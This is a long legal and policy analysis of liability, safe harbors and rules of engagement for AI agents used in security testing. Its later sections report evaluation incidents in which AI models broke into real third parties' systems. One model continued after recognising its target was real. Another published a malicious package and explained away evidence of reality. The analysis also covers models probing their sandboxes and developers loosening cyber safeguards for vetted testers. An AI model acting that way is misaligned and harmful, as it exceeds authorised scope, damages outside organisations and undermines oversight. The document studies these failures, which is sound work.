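Only a person or an organization can be a defendant, so the purpose that counts is the operator's. An agent's written reasoning can still look like evidence of intent. In Lowenstein Sandler's account, one of Anthropic's models considered whether its next step would be a real attack, then reasoned its way to the conclusion that it was still in a simulation. Another model identified its target as real and stopped. If human testers had done the same, a jury might find the first reckless and the second commendable.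 But the first model's reasoning does not show that anyone at Anthropic had doubts, and the company can take credit for the second model's restraint only to the extent that it trained or instructed the model to behave that way.

Of the three operators, only the consultant has a strong claim to good faith under the policy. The other two would have to rely on not having known, which is probably enough to avoid federal charges, at least the first time.

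### Who can still bring a case

The manual binds federal prosecutors, but its last paragraph rules out using the policy to claim a right in court. Krebs on Security (2022) reported that legal experts still advised researchers to be cautious, because the policy is not a defense at trial and doesn't protect them from civil suits. A consultant who meets all three conditions has good reason to expect that the department won't charge her. However, Crowell & Moring warn that a prosecutor may see the facts differently from even the most well-intentioned researcher. If a prosecutor disagrees about her motives and charges her, she cannot ask the judge to enforce the policy.

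The airline can sue her under the CFAA whatever the department decides. State prosecutors have their own computer crime laws and are not bound by the department's policy. The manual lists the likelihood of effective prosecution in another jurisdiction as a factor against bringing a federal case, so federal prosecutors may decline a case because they expect a state to charge the same person. The policy does not bind foreign prosecutors either, and an agent can reach a server in Australia as easily as one in Ohio.

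The department can also rewrite the manual at any time. Congress could give researchers firmer protection by adding a defense to the CFAA.

### When no person meant to get in

Suppose the errand agent downloads 4,000 strangers' invoices from the supplier's website before anyone notices, and the supplier spends $30,000 investigating. A bookkeeper at a furniture shop typed the request. The shop pays for the agent and set it running, a small software company built it, and a large AI developer trained its model. The supplier left the vulnerability in its website. None of them wanted the invoices, and each can blame at least one of the others.

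The answer depends on the legal standard, and the standards differ in how much they require a person to have wanted or known.

| Standard | What has to be shown | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The defendant meant to access the computer without permission | Most CFAA crimes, and civil claims based on them |
| Knowledge | The defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized | The federal charging policy |
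| Recklessness | The defendant ignored a risk he knew about | A CFAA offense covering damage that follows intentional access |
| Negligence | The defendant did not take reasonable care against foreseeable harm | Civil suits under state law |
| Product liability | A defect in a product caused the harm | Civil suits, mostly under state law |
| Strict liability | The defendant's product or activity caused the harm, however careful he was | Some product claims and several proposed AI laws |

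Intent is the hardest standard to apply to an agent. Alston & Bird (2026) observe that a human who knowingly exploited an unknown vulnerability to enter another organization's systems would commit a crime, while an agent that does the same may only be pursuing its assigned goal by methods outside its scope. In early August 2026, Cohen and colleagues wrote that no court had addressed how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion.

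In its August ruling on Amazon and Perplexity, the Ninth Circuit treated the user as the one who accesses a website when she uses an agent on her own computer. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) adds that the court left room for a different answer when an agent has more autonomy. If the ruling applied here, the bookkeeper would be the one who accessed the supplier's site. She intended to access it with a valid login for her own firm's invoices, but did not intend to go any further.

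Cohen and colleagues argue that recklessness could make a company liable if it tells a capable model to exploit vulnerabilities, deliberately disables the model's safeguards and leaves it some route to the internet. But the offense they cite applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and, as a result, recklessly causes damage. On the ordinary reading, recklessness is enough for the damage but not for the access. The CFAA also defines damage as harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems, so copying invoices may not count.

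The two precedents they offer don't close the gap either. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a graduate student whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers and caused damage without further direction from him. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a judge found that car owners had adequately alleged intent over a remote software update that did unintended damage. Both cases involved intended access with unintended results, since Morris had written his program to get into other people's computers and Porsche had meant to send its update to the cars. The precedents would be useful against the consultant if her search agent crashed the airline's site, but much less useful against the furniture shop.

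A prosecutor could reply that some releases are so likely to end in a break-in that the operator must have expected one. That argument gets stronger with every reported incident. It is strongest against a developer that has already had one escape and repeats the test with the same weakness.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies that plan to reduce a model's safeguards to first document the risks, the containment measures and who approved the decision. A company could use this record to defend itself against a charge of recklessness. But the record could also prove that the company knew about the risks, so it helps only if the company then acted sensibly.

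### Carelessness and defective products

Civil suits would most likely be for negligence, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. A claimant would have to show that the company that made, tested or deployed the agent failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. The natural defense, that nobody could have predicted what the agent did, was more convincing before the summer of 2026. Since then, Meta has disclosed that one of its models hacked another company during testing, and the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* notes that Google has revealed three such intrusions by Gemini.

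Under a new California law, Assembly Bill 316, a company that developed or used an AI system cannot escape liability by blaming the technology. It can still argue that its conduct did not cause the injury, or that others share the responsibility. In the invoice case, the AI developer could say that the shop let the agent act without restrictions, and the shop could say that it could not inspect the model.

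The supplier would face another obstacle, because many US states do not allow negligence claims for purely financial loss, without injury to a person or damage to property. The supplier spent its $30,000 on consultants, so its lawyers would need to fit that cost into an exception or find a contract that someone had broken. Its agreement with the furniture shop might be the best place to look.

The supplier's customers could also sue it for leaving their invoices exposed, and it could then try to recover the money from the shop or the AI developer. Companies that run a test could similarly try to recover money from one another. Meta attributed its model's unplanned internet access to a misconfiguration by Irregular, the outside firm conducting the evaluation.

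The law of agency governs what one person does on another's behalf, and it could apply to an operator who didn't choose the access. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects the doctrine of ratification to matter for AI agents. Under this doctrine, an operator that learns what its agent did without permission and keeps the benefit can end up in the same legal position as one that approved the act. If the furniture shop finds its competitors' invoices in the download folder and uses them to negotiate better prices, it would have trouble maintaining that the download was an accident. Deleting the invoices and telling the supplier would put it in a much stronger position.

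Product liability concerns the agent itself rather than people's conduct. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* says some courts have begun to treat AI systems as products. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, for example, a judge let a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer go ahead. In the invoice case, a court would have to decide whether an agent that tries the next number after a failed download has a defective design. The supplier could argue that the agent should have stopped and asked. The developer could answer that customers pay for persistence and that changing a number in a web address is usually harmless. *AI as a Product* also notes that it is hard to divide responsibility among developers, data providers, deployers and users.

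The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would put such claims into federal law. It would allow suits on four grounds: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect. Under the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, anyone who substantially modifies a product is a developer, so the small company that built the agent could count as a developer along with the company that trained the model. Drug & Device Law (2025), a blog by lawyers who defend product cases, objects that the bill's findings appear to rest on chatbot lawsuits in which no court had yet decided who was liable.

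Courts will test few of these theories unless somebody sues. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. According to Lowenstein Sandler, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI traced the activity to its own test. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said in August that he had no plans to sue, though he worried about attacks by agents whose creators are not accountable for what the agents do.

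### Duties for the agent or for its makers

The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* proposes applying the law directly to AI agents by making them "legal actors" with legal duties but no rights. The aim is for agents to obey the law, which requires someone to be able to tell which of their actions are illegal. Courts generally cannot judge whether an action is legal if the actor has no legal status. Under the proposal, one could say that the errand agent had violated the CFAA, just as one could of a person.

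This would give developers a clearer standard for training. The agent still couldn't pay the supplier's bill, since an agent with duties and no rights owns nothing. A court would also have to decide what intent means for an agent before it could find that the agent had broken a law that punishes only intentional access.

Other proposals assign liability directly to the people and companies behind the agent. In recommendations to Congress, the Institute for Law & AI also favors attributing liability to a responsible person or company when a model acts without human oversight. It recommends joint and several liability, which would let the supplier collect the full $30,000 from any one of the responsible parties and leave them to divide the cost among themselves. The two ideas are compatible, since a law could use the agent's duties to decide whether something wrong had happened and then make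 a company pay.

A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would rule out any defense that a model "acted on its own". The bill would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. The institute's separate proposal for strict liability would go further by removing the need to prove fault. Victims would have six years from discovering an injury to sue, and developers could not use contracts to pass the cost to customers (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

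The best argument for strict liability is that victims may struggle to get evidence of carelessness. Lowenstein Sandler points out that in both the OpenAI and the Anthropic incidents, the party that caused the intrusion held the main record of it. A victim who has to prove carelessness needs to know what the developer's staff did and when, and may have to sue before seeing any of that record. Under strict liability, the victim would need to show only that the developer's agent caused the harm.

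The case against making the developer pay regardless is that someone else is often better placed to prevent the harm. The furniture shop could have limited its agent to one folder, and the supplier could have fixed its website years ago. Both have less reason to take care if the developer pays anyway. Developers might also make their models refuse legitimate security requests more often.

### Liability for unintended actions

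*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported in October that Representative Lori Trahan had drafted the CLAIM Act, a bill to clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm and make it easier for third parties to sue. In Europe, a proposed AI Liability Directive is no longer under consideration, but *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such rules after the agent incidents, including rules for harm that systems cause during testing.

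The SAFE AI Act would deal most directly with access that nobody intended. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline in November 2026 and a discussion draft on December 2. Jacobs complained in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) that AI companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". The draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

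Such a clause would avoid the main difficulty with the CFAA, because lack of intent would no longer protect the developer. The company whose server the test agent entered would have a claim against the developer. The supplier in the invoice case probably would too, even though the developer had never heard of the supplier or the furniture shop.

What the clause covers would depend largely on whose intention counts. If "unintended" means that the operator did not intend the action, the clause would cover the errand agent but not the search agent, which did what the consultant asked. If it means that the developer did not intend the action, the clause might also cover a criminal who tricks a model into attacking a bank. The developer would then have the much larger burden of being responsible for its customers' crimes as well as its model's mistakes. Congress ought to specify in the final text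 whose intention it means.

Liability could also affect whether developers admit to what their agents have done. A developer that learns from its logs that its agent broke into a system unnoticed may be sued if it tells the victim. The outline would require AI companies to report incidents, which would make staying silent riskier, and would let states adopt stronger protections. Hashim and colleagues expect most of the bill's measures to take effect only 18 months after it passes. Until Congress acts, a company has to rely on state negligence law, its contracts and a 1986 statute that punishes intentional access if an agent enters its systems by accident.

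## What a safe harbor promises, and to whom

An owner can settle much of this in advance. If the airline in the earlier example publishes a safe harbor, the consultant knows the airline's position on her testing before her agent sends the first request. Many owners adopt a standard text. One is the *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement* from HackerOne, which runs the largest bug bounty platform and hosts disclosure programs for other organizations. Another is disclose.io's *Safe Harbor*, a template that anyone may copy into an existing policy.

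### Clause by clause

The Gold Standard text begins by defining the research it protects. The definition uses almost the same words as the Justice Department's charging policy, including the condition that the finder enters "solely" to test for flaws or fix them. HackerOne (2022) launched the text six months after the policy came out.

The airline then declares such research to be "authorized activity". This is the most valuable clause, because it gives a consultant who meets the conditions permission to enter the booking site, rather than forgiveness afterward. disclose.io's template treats the work as authorized under laws against hacking and laws against breaking digital locks.

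Both texts also waive conflicting terms of service. The airline's website terms may well ban automated access, and without a waiver the airline could invite testing and still sue for breach of those terms.

The wording of the promise not to sue varies. Under the Gold Standard, the airline promises not to bring legal action against the finder or report her. In disclose.io's template, the owner promises not to "initiate or support" legal action over accidental, good-faith violations of its policy, so the airline also couldn't help one of its suppliers sue her. The template doesn't mention reports to the police, but disclose.io's shorter version, *Simple Safe Harbor*, rules them out for inadvertent violations.

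If a third party takes the finder to court, the owner promises only to make it known that she was following its policy. That statement could help her in court, but the owner does not promise to pay for her lawyer. GitHub expressly declines in its safe harbor to defend or compensate finders in such cases.

In return, the finder must make a good-faith effort to follow the program's guidelines and ask before doing anything doubtful. The Gold Standard applies only while the program is active, so an agent that runs for weeks on a saved copy of the policy could keep testing after the protection has ended.

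The texts do not settle who decides whether the finder acted in good faith. HackerOne argues in its guidance to program owners that an organization should not decide this alone, or withdraw protection afterwards because of a disagreement, but the clause that owners publish includes neither point. GitHub reserves the "sole right" to decide whether a violation was accidental or in good faith.

### What no owner can promise

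The airline can give up only its own claims, so it cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. Its declaration would make a hacking charge hard to prove, though, because the prosecutor would have to show that the consultant lacked authorization, most likely by arguing that she had broken its conditions.

The airline also cannot waive the claims of passengers whose bookings the tester reads, or those of the payment processor behind its checkout page. Both model texts include a warning that they do not bind third parties. HackerOne suggests that a clear authorization may help an owner show that a tester's access was not a reportable data breach under some privacy laws, but regulators and courts decide whether it was.

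### Whether the text covers an agent

Neither text mentions AI or automation, and both address the finder as "you". Nobody can sue an agent, so the promise is useful to its operator rather than to the agent itself. HackerOne's member terms (HackerOne, 2026) define a member as an individual or entity and make the account holder responsible for all activity on the account. On the most natural reading, an agent is a tool like any scanner, and the safe harbor protects an operator who uses one and meets the conditions.

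Even if the supplier has adopted the Gold Standard and the invoice page is in scope, the "solely" condition again excludes the bookkeeper when his agent opens a stranger's invoice. The definition would cover the consultant, whose agent did the same thing on the same page.

The instruction to ask first is also awkward because it assumes that the tester will be unsure at some point. A human tester who is unsure about a page can stop and send an email. An agent will do so only if its developer or operator has set it up to stop when unsure, and it may then have to wait through a weekend for the answer.

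### Program rules on automation and AI

Platforms and individual programs add their own rules, and a finder who ignores them may lose the safe harbor. The main rules are in GitHub's *Rules of Engagement* for its bounty program and in the codes of three bug bounty platforms: HackerOne's *Code of Conduct*, Intigriti's *Community Code of Conduct*, and Bugcrowd's *Code of Conduct*.

| Program or platform | Automated tools and AI | What a person has to do |
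|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Allowed unless they produce excessive traffic | Validate a tool's output before submitting it |
| HackerOne | AI encouraged, but agents may not be fully autonomous | Investigate, validate and confirm each finding before submitting it |
| Intigriti | AI encouraged; individual programs may ban or limit automation | Personally identify and verify each flaw, and disclose the use of AI |
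| Bugcrowd | Generative AI allowed if confidential information stays confidential | Manually review and validate any report written with AI |

GitHub's rule is the easiest to apply to an agent, because it limits traffic regardless of the tool. Running one scan against one host is fine, but sending 65,000 requests in two minutes is excessive. An operator can build that limit into the software. Intigriti's requirement to "personally identify" a flaw is much harder to apply when an agent finds one unsupervised.

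Most of the human review in these rules takes place just before a report is submitted, after the agent has already sent its requests to the owner's servers. This reduces the burden on the people who read reports but does little to protect the system under test. HackerOne's penalties have a similar emphasis. Submitting unverified reports on a large scale earns a final warning for the first offense and a permanent ban for the third. For unsafe testing that degrades a service, the standard scale starts with an educational notice and reaches a permanent ban only at the sixth offense, though HackerOne can move faster in serious cases. Bugcrowd's *Standard Disclosure Terms* protect the target more directly by requiring finders to suspend all automated tools if they notice the target slowing down.

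When HackerOne first set out its rules for AI agents, which it calls hackbots, Prins wrote in *Welcome, Hackbots* that the agents were not to be fully autonomous "yet". HackerOne's current code omits the word "yet".

Operators may not expect the confidentiality rules. HackerOne's *Commercial Community Member (CCM) Terms and Conditions* (2026) forbid companies that take part in its programs from putting non-public information from the platform, expressly including vulnerability details and credentials, into third-party AI tools without permission. A small testing firm usually builds its agent on a large developer's model, so it might break this rule as soon as the agent reads the brief for a private program. The terms also require companies to identify themselves as companies, but not to label reports that an agent produced.

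The best count of individual programs' policies is pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), by the makers of an AI testing tool. They used software to search the policies of 590 HackerOne programs for words such as "automated" and "scanner". They counted 131 programs that ban automation, 198 that discourage or limit it, 259 that don't mention it, and only two that explicitly allow it. They also found that 171 programs (29%) had adopted the Gold Standard text.

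The figure of two is probably too low. pwnkit counted programs with rate limits among those that discourage automation, but an owner that asks testers to stay under five requests a second has in effect agreed to automated testing. pwnkit warns that silence is not consent under HackerOne's code. But the code encourages members to use AI to find vulnerabilities, subject to each program's restrictions, so a supervised agent is probably welcome where a program has set none. An operator who sends an agent to one of the 131 programs with bans, however, has not made a good-faith effort to follow its guidelines and so has no safe harbor there.

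An agent also needs to know which systems it may test. HackerOne publishes each program's scope in a machine-readable form, but for 23 of the 292 programs that pay bounties, pwnkit found no usable targets there because the real scope was in the written policy. An agent that relies on the machine-readable scope skips those programs, while one that guesses from the policy may test a server that is out of scope.

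### Ninety-nine hosts and one mistake

Suppose the airline's program lists 99 hosts, and the consultant's agent tests all of them within the rules. A page on one of them links to an unlisted host for the airline's loyalty scheme. The agent follows the link, changes a membership number and receives a stranger's name and address.

Her work on the 99 listed hosts should keep its protection under the Gold Standard, which requires a good-faith effort to comply rather than perfect compliance. Intigriti's wording is stricter. It offers safe harbor "on the condition that" researchers follow the program's rules, so a hostile company could argue that one breach forfeits all protection. The code more plausibly means that she lacks protection only for the host she should have left alone.

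If the airline runs the loyalty site itself, it can overlook the mistake. Under disclose.io's template, it has promised to do so if the violation was accidental and in good faith. This promise not to sue over the visit is weaker than permission for it, because a prosecutor could still treat the access as unauthorized.

If a marketing company runs the site, the airline's promise doesn't bind that company. This is a common problem, and GitHub's rules warn that other companies operate some subdomains of GitHub.com. Before GitHub shares the content of a report with an affected third party, it gets that party's written commitment not to take legal action, and it reveals the finder's identity only with the finder's written permission. Such terms would help the consultant only if the marketing company hasn't already found her agent in its own logs.

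Both outcomes also depend on whether the mistake was an accident, which is harder to decide when an agent made it. The agent chose the hundredth host, perhaps after noting that it was not on the list. But the promise is to the consultant, so the airline should look at what she did. If she set up a filter to block every unlisted address and it failed, the mistake was clearly an accident. If she only told the agent to stay in scope, the airline might reasonably excuse her once. If she told it to "test the airline" and never supplied the list, she made no real effort to comply.

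What she does afterwards also matters. Intigriti asks finders who accidentally come across an out-of-scope flaw to report it without expecting a bounty, and not to knowingly continue testing there. If the consultant reads the log and then runs the same agent unchanged the next night, she can hardly call the second visit an accident.

### HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research

On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced a second text, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which protects people who test AI systems. An organization that adopts it authorizes research on AI systems that it owns or controls, such as attempts to bypass a model's safety measures or provoke unintended outputs. If the airline adopted it, a researcher could try to talk the airline's chatbot into inventing a refund policy, but the consultant's agent would gain no right to probe the booking database.

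HackerOne wrote a separate text because flaws in AI systems often involve no break-in. Its chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the Justice Department's policy does not necessarily apply to all AI research. Company policies often leave the same gap. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% addressed AI security in their disclosure documents.

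A program can adopt either framework or both. HackerOne turns on the Gold Standard by default for new programs, but program owners have to select the AI framework themselves. Neither framework changes a program's scope.

### Protection by law

An owner's promise covers only its own systems. A few countries protect finders by law or through their prosecutors. That protection extends to nearly every owner's systems in the country but comes with stricter conditions.

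Belgium goes furthest. A law of April 2024 lets any "natural or legal person" look for flaws in systems located in Belgium, even without the owner's consent, according to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium (CCB). The finder must not intend fraud or harm, and must do no more than is necessary to show that the flaw exists. Unauthorized access and copying some data can be proportionate, but malware, password guessing, phishing and deleting data generally are not. The finder must send a short notice to both the owner and the CCB within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours, and may not publish without the CCB's agreement. The finder may not ask for money unless the owner agreed to it beforehand. Some bodies, including the police, the defense ministry and the most sensitive nuclear sites, require a written agreement before any testing. The courts ultimately decide whether a finder met the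 conditions.

Belgian law does not require a human finder, since a company that runs an agent is a legal person. But the deadlines are based on the assumption that somebody notices the find. The 24 hours start when the finder "should reasonably have known" of a potential flaw, after a reasonable time to check it. If an agent confirms a flaw on Friday night and its operator doesn't read the log until Monday, the operator would have to argue that it was reasonable not to check over the weekend.

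Reporting many findings would be even harder, because the CCB requires a separate notification for each affected organization. If an agent found Satchel's flaw on the websites of 300 Belgian companies, its operator would have to send 300 short notices within a day and 300 full reports within three days, each as a Word or PDF file.

Portugal's protection took effect on April 3, 2026, according to a timeline from the law firm Garrigues. Under the main conditions listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers*, researchers must not act for economic advantage, violate protected personal data, steal or alter data, or use denial-of-service attacks or phishing. Cybersecurity Help's *Portugal updates legislation to protect ethical security research* adds that normal compensation is acceptable. Researchers must also report immediately to the owner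 and the national cybersecurity center, and delete any data within ten days of the fix.

These conditions fit a salaried researcher who uses an agent, but they are a poorer fit for a start-up that tests strangers' websites to advertise its product, because the publicity could easily count as economic advantage. An operator can report "immediately" only if the agent tells them what it has found.

The Netherlands relies on its prosecutors' discretion. Under the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's policy on coordinated disclosure, prosecutors consider whether the finder acted in an important public interest, went further than necessary, or could have used a less intrusive method. They can apply the last two questions to an agent's log as easily as to a person's actions. An agent that downloads 4,000 invoices when two would have proved the flaw has gone further than necessary. The public-interest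 question concerns a human purpose, so it would not favor the bookkeeper, who only wanted his own invoices.

When Portugal changed its law, the UK was still considering a change to its own. In December 2025, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at adding a defense for researchers to the Computer Misuse Act 1990. His announcement gave researchers no legal protection, though HackerOne's *A Safer Future for Security Research* welcomed it as an important step.

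All these protections apply only within the country that grants them, and an agent may test a system in another country without noticing. Belgian law protects research on systems located in Belgium, wherever their owners are based. If a Brussels company keeps its website on a server in Ireland, a finder who tests it may be subject to Irish law.

### The model developer's permission

A model may refuse to test a system for an operator even when the system's owner has consented. AI developers block many requests that look like hacking, and an owner's safe harbor does not require them to allow those requests. Some developers now loosen these safeguards for testers they have vetted.

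Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program in October 2026. The Hacker News describes three levels of access. Defense Access is for work such as analyzing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. Red Team Access adds authorized penetration testing. Specialized Access has the fewest safeguards and is for a small number of verified organizations authorized to test safety systems.

The access level greatly affects what the safeguards block. On 50 tasks from the CyScenarioBench evaluation, Claude Opus 5.5's safeguards blocked every task on the first prompt for users outside the program. With Defense Access, they blocked 46. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as without safeguards.

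This permission is separate from the owner's. A verified firm still commits an offense if it attacks a company that never agreed to a test, and a tester with a signed contract but no verification may get no help from the model. Anthropic's vetting can establish that a firm does penetration testing, but not that it has a contract for a particular target.

US state law does little to align the two permissions. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* found that none of the ten measures contains a safe harbor for authorized research that uses a large AI model. Connecticut's definition of a cyberattack excludes authorized tests, but a developer may still treat such a test as misuse and block it. Michigan's bill exempts evaluating the model itself, which helps an AI company test its own product but not a researcher who uses the model to test someone else's system.

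disclose.io points out that only a handful of large providers set these filters, so their decisions affect almost every tester. New York's law, for example, applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A tester whom they all refuse can turn to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without asking. So can a criminal, which is one reason to doubt that refusing verified testers prevents much harm.

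### Whether to extend the promise to agents

The case for naming agents in safe harbors is that agents are already in use, and harmful ones will run with or without an owner's permission. Prins, who co-founded HackerOne, argues that every vulnerability found and fixed makes the internet stronger, no matter who or what finds it, and that criminals are adding AI to their own tools. A ban on automation stops the consultant, because she reads the policy, but it doesn't stop criminals. Clear wording would also help her with the 259 programs that don't mention automation.

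Owners made their safe harbor promises when testers were human and therefore few and slow. Promising not to sue any well-meaning stranger is a much larger commitment when each stranger can run a thousand agents. If 500 operators each keep their traffic within a reasonable limit, the owner's servers can still receive 500 times that limit. An attacker who was caught early could also claim to be running a research agent.

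In 2026, Bugcrowd traced many low-quality reports to security firms that seemed to be training AI systems on live targets. The firms submitted the reports from several accounts and used the reviewers' verdicts to teach their AI systems what counted as a valid finding. The targets' owners had invited people to help secure their systems, but these firms used the invitation to develop a product. That breaks Bugcrowd's terms and would probably also fail the "solely" condition in the Gold Standard.

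The objection supports attaching conditions more than it supports excluding agents. Platforms have started by identifying operators. HackerOne now requires identity verification before anyone can submit to a bounty program, according to *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026), and each company account must have a named owner who verifies their identity every year. But these checks apply only to people with accounts, so an agent that probes the airline's site for a week and finds nothing to report may never have to identify its operator.

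The CCB recommends that finders identify themselves during the test, for example with a header, a line of text sent with each request to a website. If a safe harbor required this of agents, the airline could see how many agents were on its site, tell them apart from unidentified visitors and ask an operator to slow down. Criminals could copy the header, so the airline would still have to check that the named operator was behind the traffic.

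Mass probing is a more serious objection to laws like Belgium's than to voluntary promises. An owner that offers safe harbor voluntarily can later lower the traffic limit, ban automation or close the program. A Belgian company cannot opt out of the statute, so if thousands of agents test its website proportionately and report on time, it has no obvious way to stop them.

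## Rules of engagement for a tester that is software

An owner who hires a tester can set much more specific terms than one who publishes a safe harbor for strangers, and the two sides put those terms in the rules of engagement. Special Publication 800-115, a widely used guide to security testing that NIST, the US standards agency, published in 2008, defines rules of engagement as detailed guidelines and constraints that are settled before a test starts and that authorize the testers to carry out defined activities without further permission. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard, written by practitioners, separates the scope (what the testers will test) from the rules of engagement (how they will test it). In practice, both often go into the same signed document.

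### The parts, and what people add to them

No document covers everything that can happen during a test. A human tester fills the gaps with common sense, usually without noticing.

| Part | What it settles | What a human tester adds unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | The addresses, applications or buildings to test | Notices that a site with the right name belongs to another business |
| Exclusions | Systems to leave alone, such as a supplier's | Suspects that a similar system missing from the list is also off limits |
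| Methods | Techniques the testers may use, such as guessing passwords | Knows that fraud is out of the question even if no rule mentions it |
| Hours | When testing may take place | Holds off if the owner is in the middle of an emergency |
| Data handling | What the testers may copy, and when they must delete it | Stops reading on seeing a stranger's medical history |
| Contacts | Whom to call, by day and by night | Calls when something seems odd, even if no rule requires it |
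| Stop conditions | Events that pause or end the test | Stops for events that nobody foresaw |
| Signed authority | Who permitted the test | Shows the letter to a police officer and waits |

A program can check a clock or a signature, so the rules on hours and signatures depend least on judgment, while those on methods and stop conditions depend on it most. Contracts rarely forbid testers to invent several people and have them pester a volunteer, because no client expects a professional to try it. After De Mercurio and Wynn set off the alarm at the Iowa courthouse, they waited for someone to come, as any sensible person in their position would. An agent might wait too, but its operator can't assume that it will.

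### Three incidents without a stated scope

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests for similar accidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, a model had broken into real systems. Three organizations were affected, one of them in four of the runs.

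All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data (the flag). Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but it did not limit where they could look for the flag or list any targets or exclusions. The practice machines, which the outside firm Irregular provided, did have internet access because the two companies had misunderstood each other about the setup.

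The three models behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** failed to get into its fictional target, found a real company with nearly the same name, and broke into that instead. In all four runs, its written reasoning eventually identified the company's systems as real, and in all four it carried on.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a booby-trapped package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, so that its fictional target would install it. Fifteen real systems installed it. Early in the run, the model reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, and never revisited the question.
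- **An internal research model** lost its target partway through, because the practice machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It looked elsewhere and broke into an unrelated company's application. Later it recognized that the company was real, and stopped.

Anthropic began its review on July 23, found the incidents the next day and notified the organizations on July 27. The earliest incident dated from April. Neither of the two organizations Anthropic could reach had noticed anything. Lowenstein Sandler suggests that companies check whether their contracts with AI vendors require notice of an incident that begins in the vendor's environment and reaches their own.

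In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which models don't behave as their developer intends. It was also somewhat encouraged that its newest model was the one that stopped.

By September, Anthropic had become more critical of its models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the exit command didn't work because of a misconfiguration, and it eventually broke into a third party's machine. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records of other runs and found nothing else as serious.

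The September assessment also questions whether the models' stated belief in a simulation was sincere. Anthropic showed each output that Mythos 5 had received during its run, without context, to separate copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be probable signs of a real system, while the model had clearly labeled only about 1% that way during the incident. The model could recognize the evidence but explained it away while pursuing the flag.

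The research model's decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic replayed the run many times from the moment the model recognized the real company, and the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays.

When Anthropic interrupted Opus 4.7 mid-run to ask questions, 89% of the time the model answered that the company was real, and 75% of the time it answered that it had authorization. Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system. Every time, the model answered that the authorization did not cover such a system. A human tester would normally have checked this before starting.

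METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it an initial eight weeks of access to staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents.

### Would a stated scope have been enough?

Anthropic said in its July review that the models probably would not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. The company's later experiments support this view for one model and weaken it for another.

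The best support comes from Anthropic's replays of parts of Opus 4.7's run with small changes. With no changes, the model acted against the real company in about 69% of replays. A record showing that the company was a real, long-established business barely changed the rate, to 67%. A banner on the company's system denying permission cut it to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was reading pages. A firm note from the operator prohibiting access cut it to zero. The model had apparently assumed that it had permission, and a scope statement would have corrected the assumption.

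Mythos 5 was harder to deter. Evidence that the internet was real made it more likely to mention that possibility, but not significantly less likely to continue. Anthropic also tested a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and in 40% when three turns did.

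The real runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions in its run. A scope statement at the top of the prompt would soon have been far back in the context, but the model would have read it before committing to any plan. In the replays, Anthropic inserted its reminders close to the harmful actions, so the replays don't establish how well an opening statement would have worked. They do give operators a good reason to repeat the scope throughout a run, which software can do automatically.

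Anthropic also built simulated tests in which the model could succeed only by going beyond a limit. One was a capture-the-flag task whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. The other consisted of ordinary programming and data tasks that the model could not finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the sealed environment it was supposed to stay in. The table shows the share of runs in which each model went beyond the limit.

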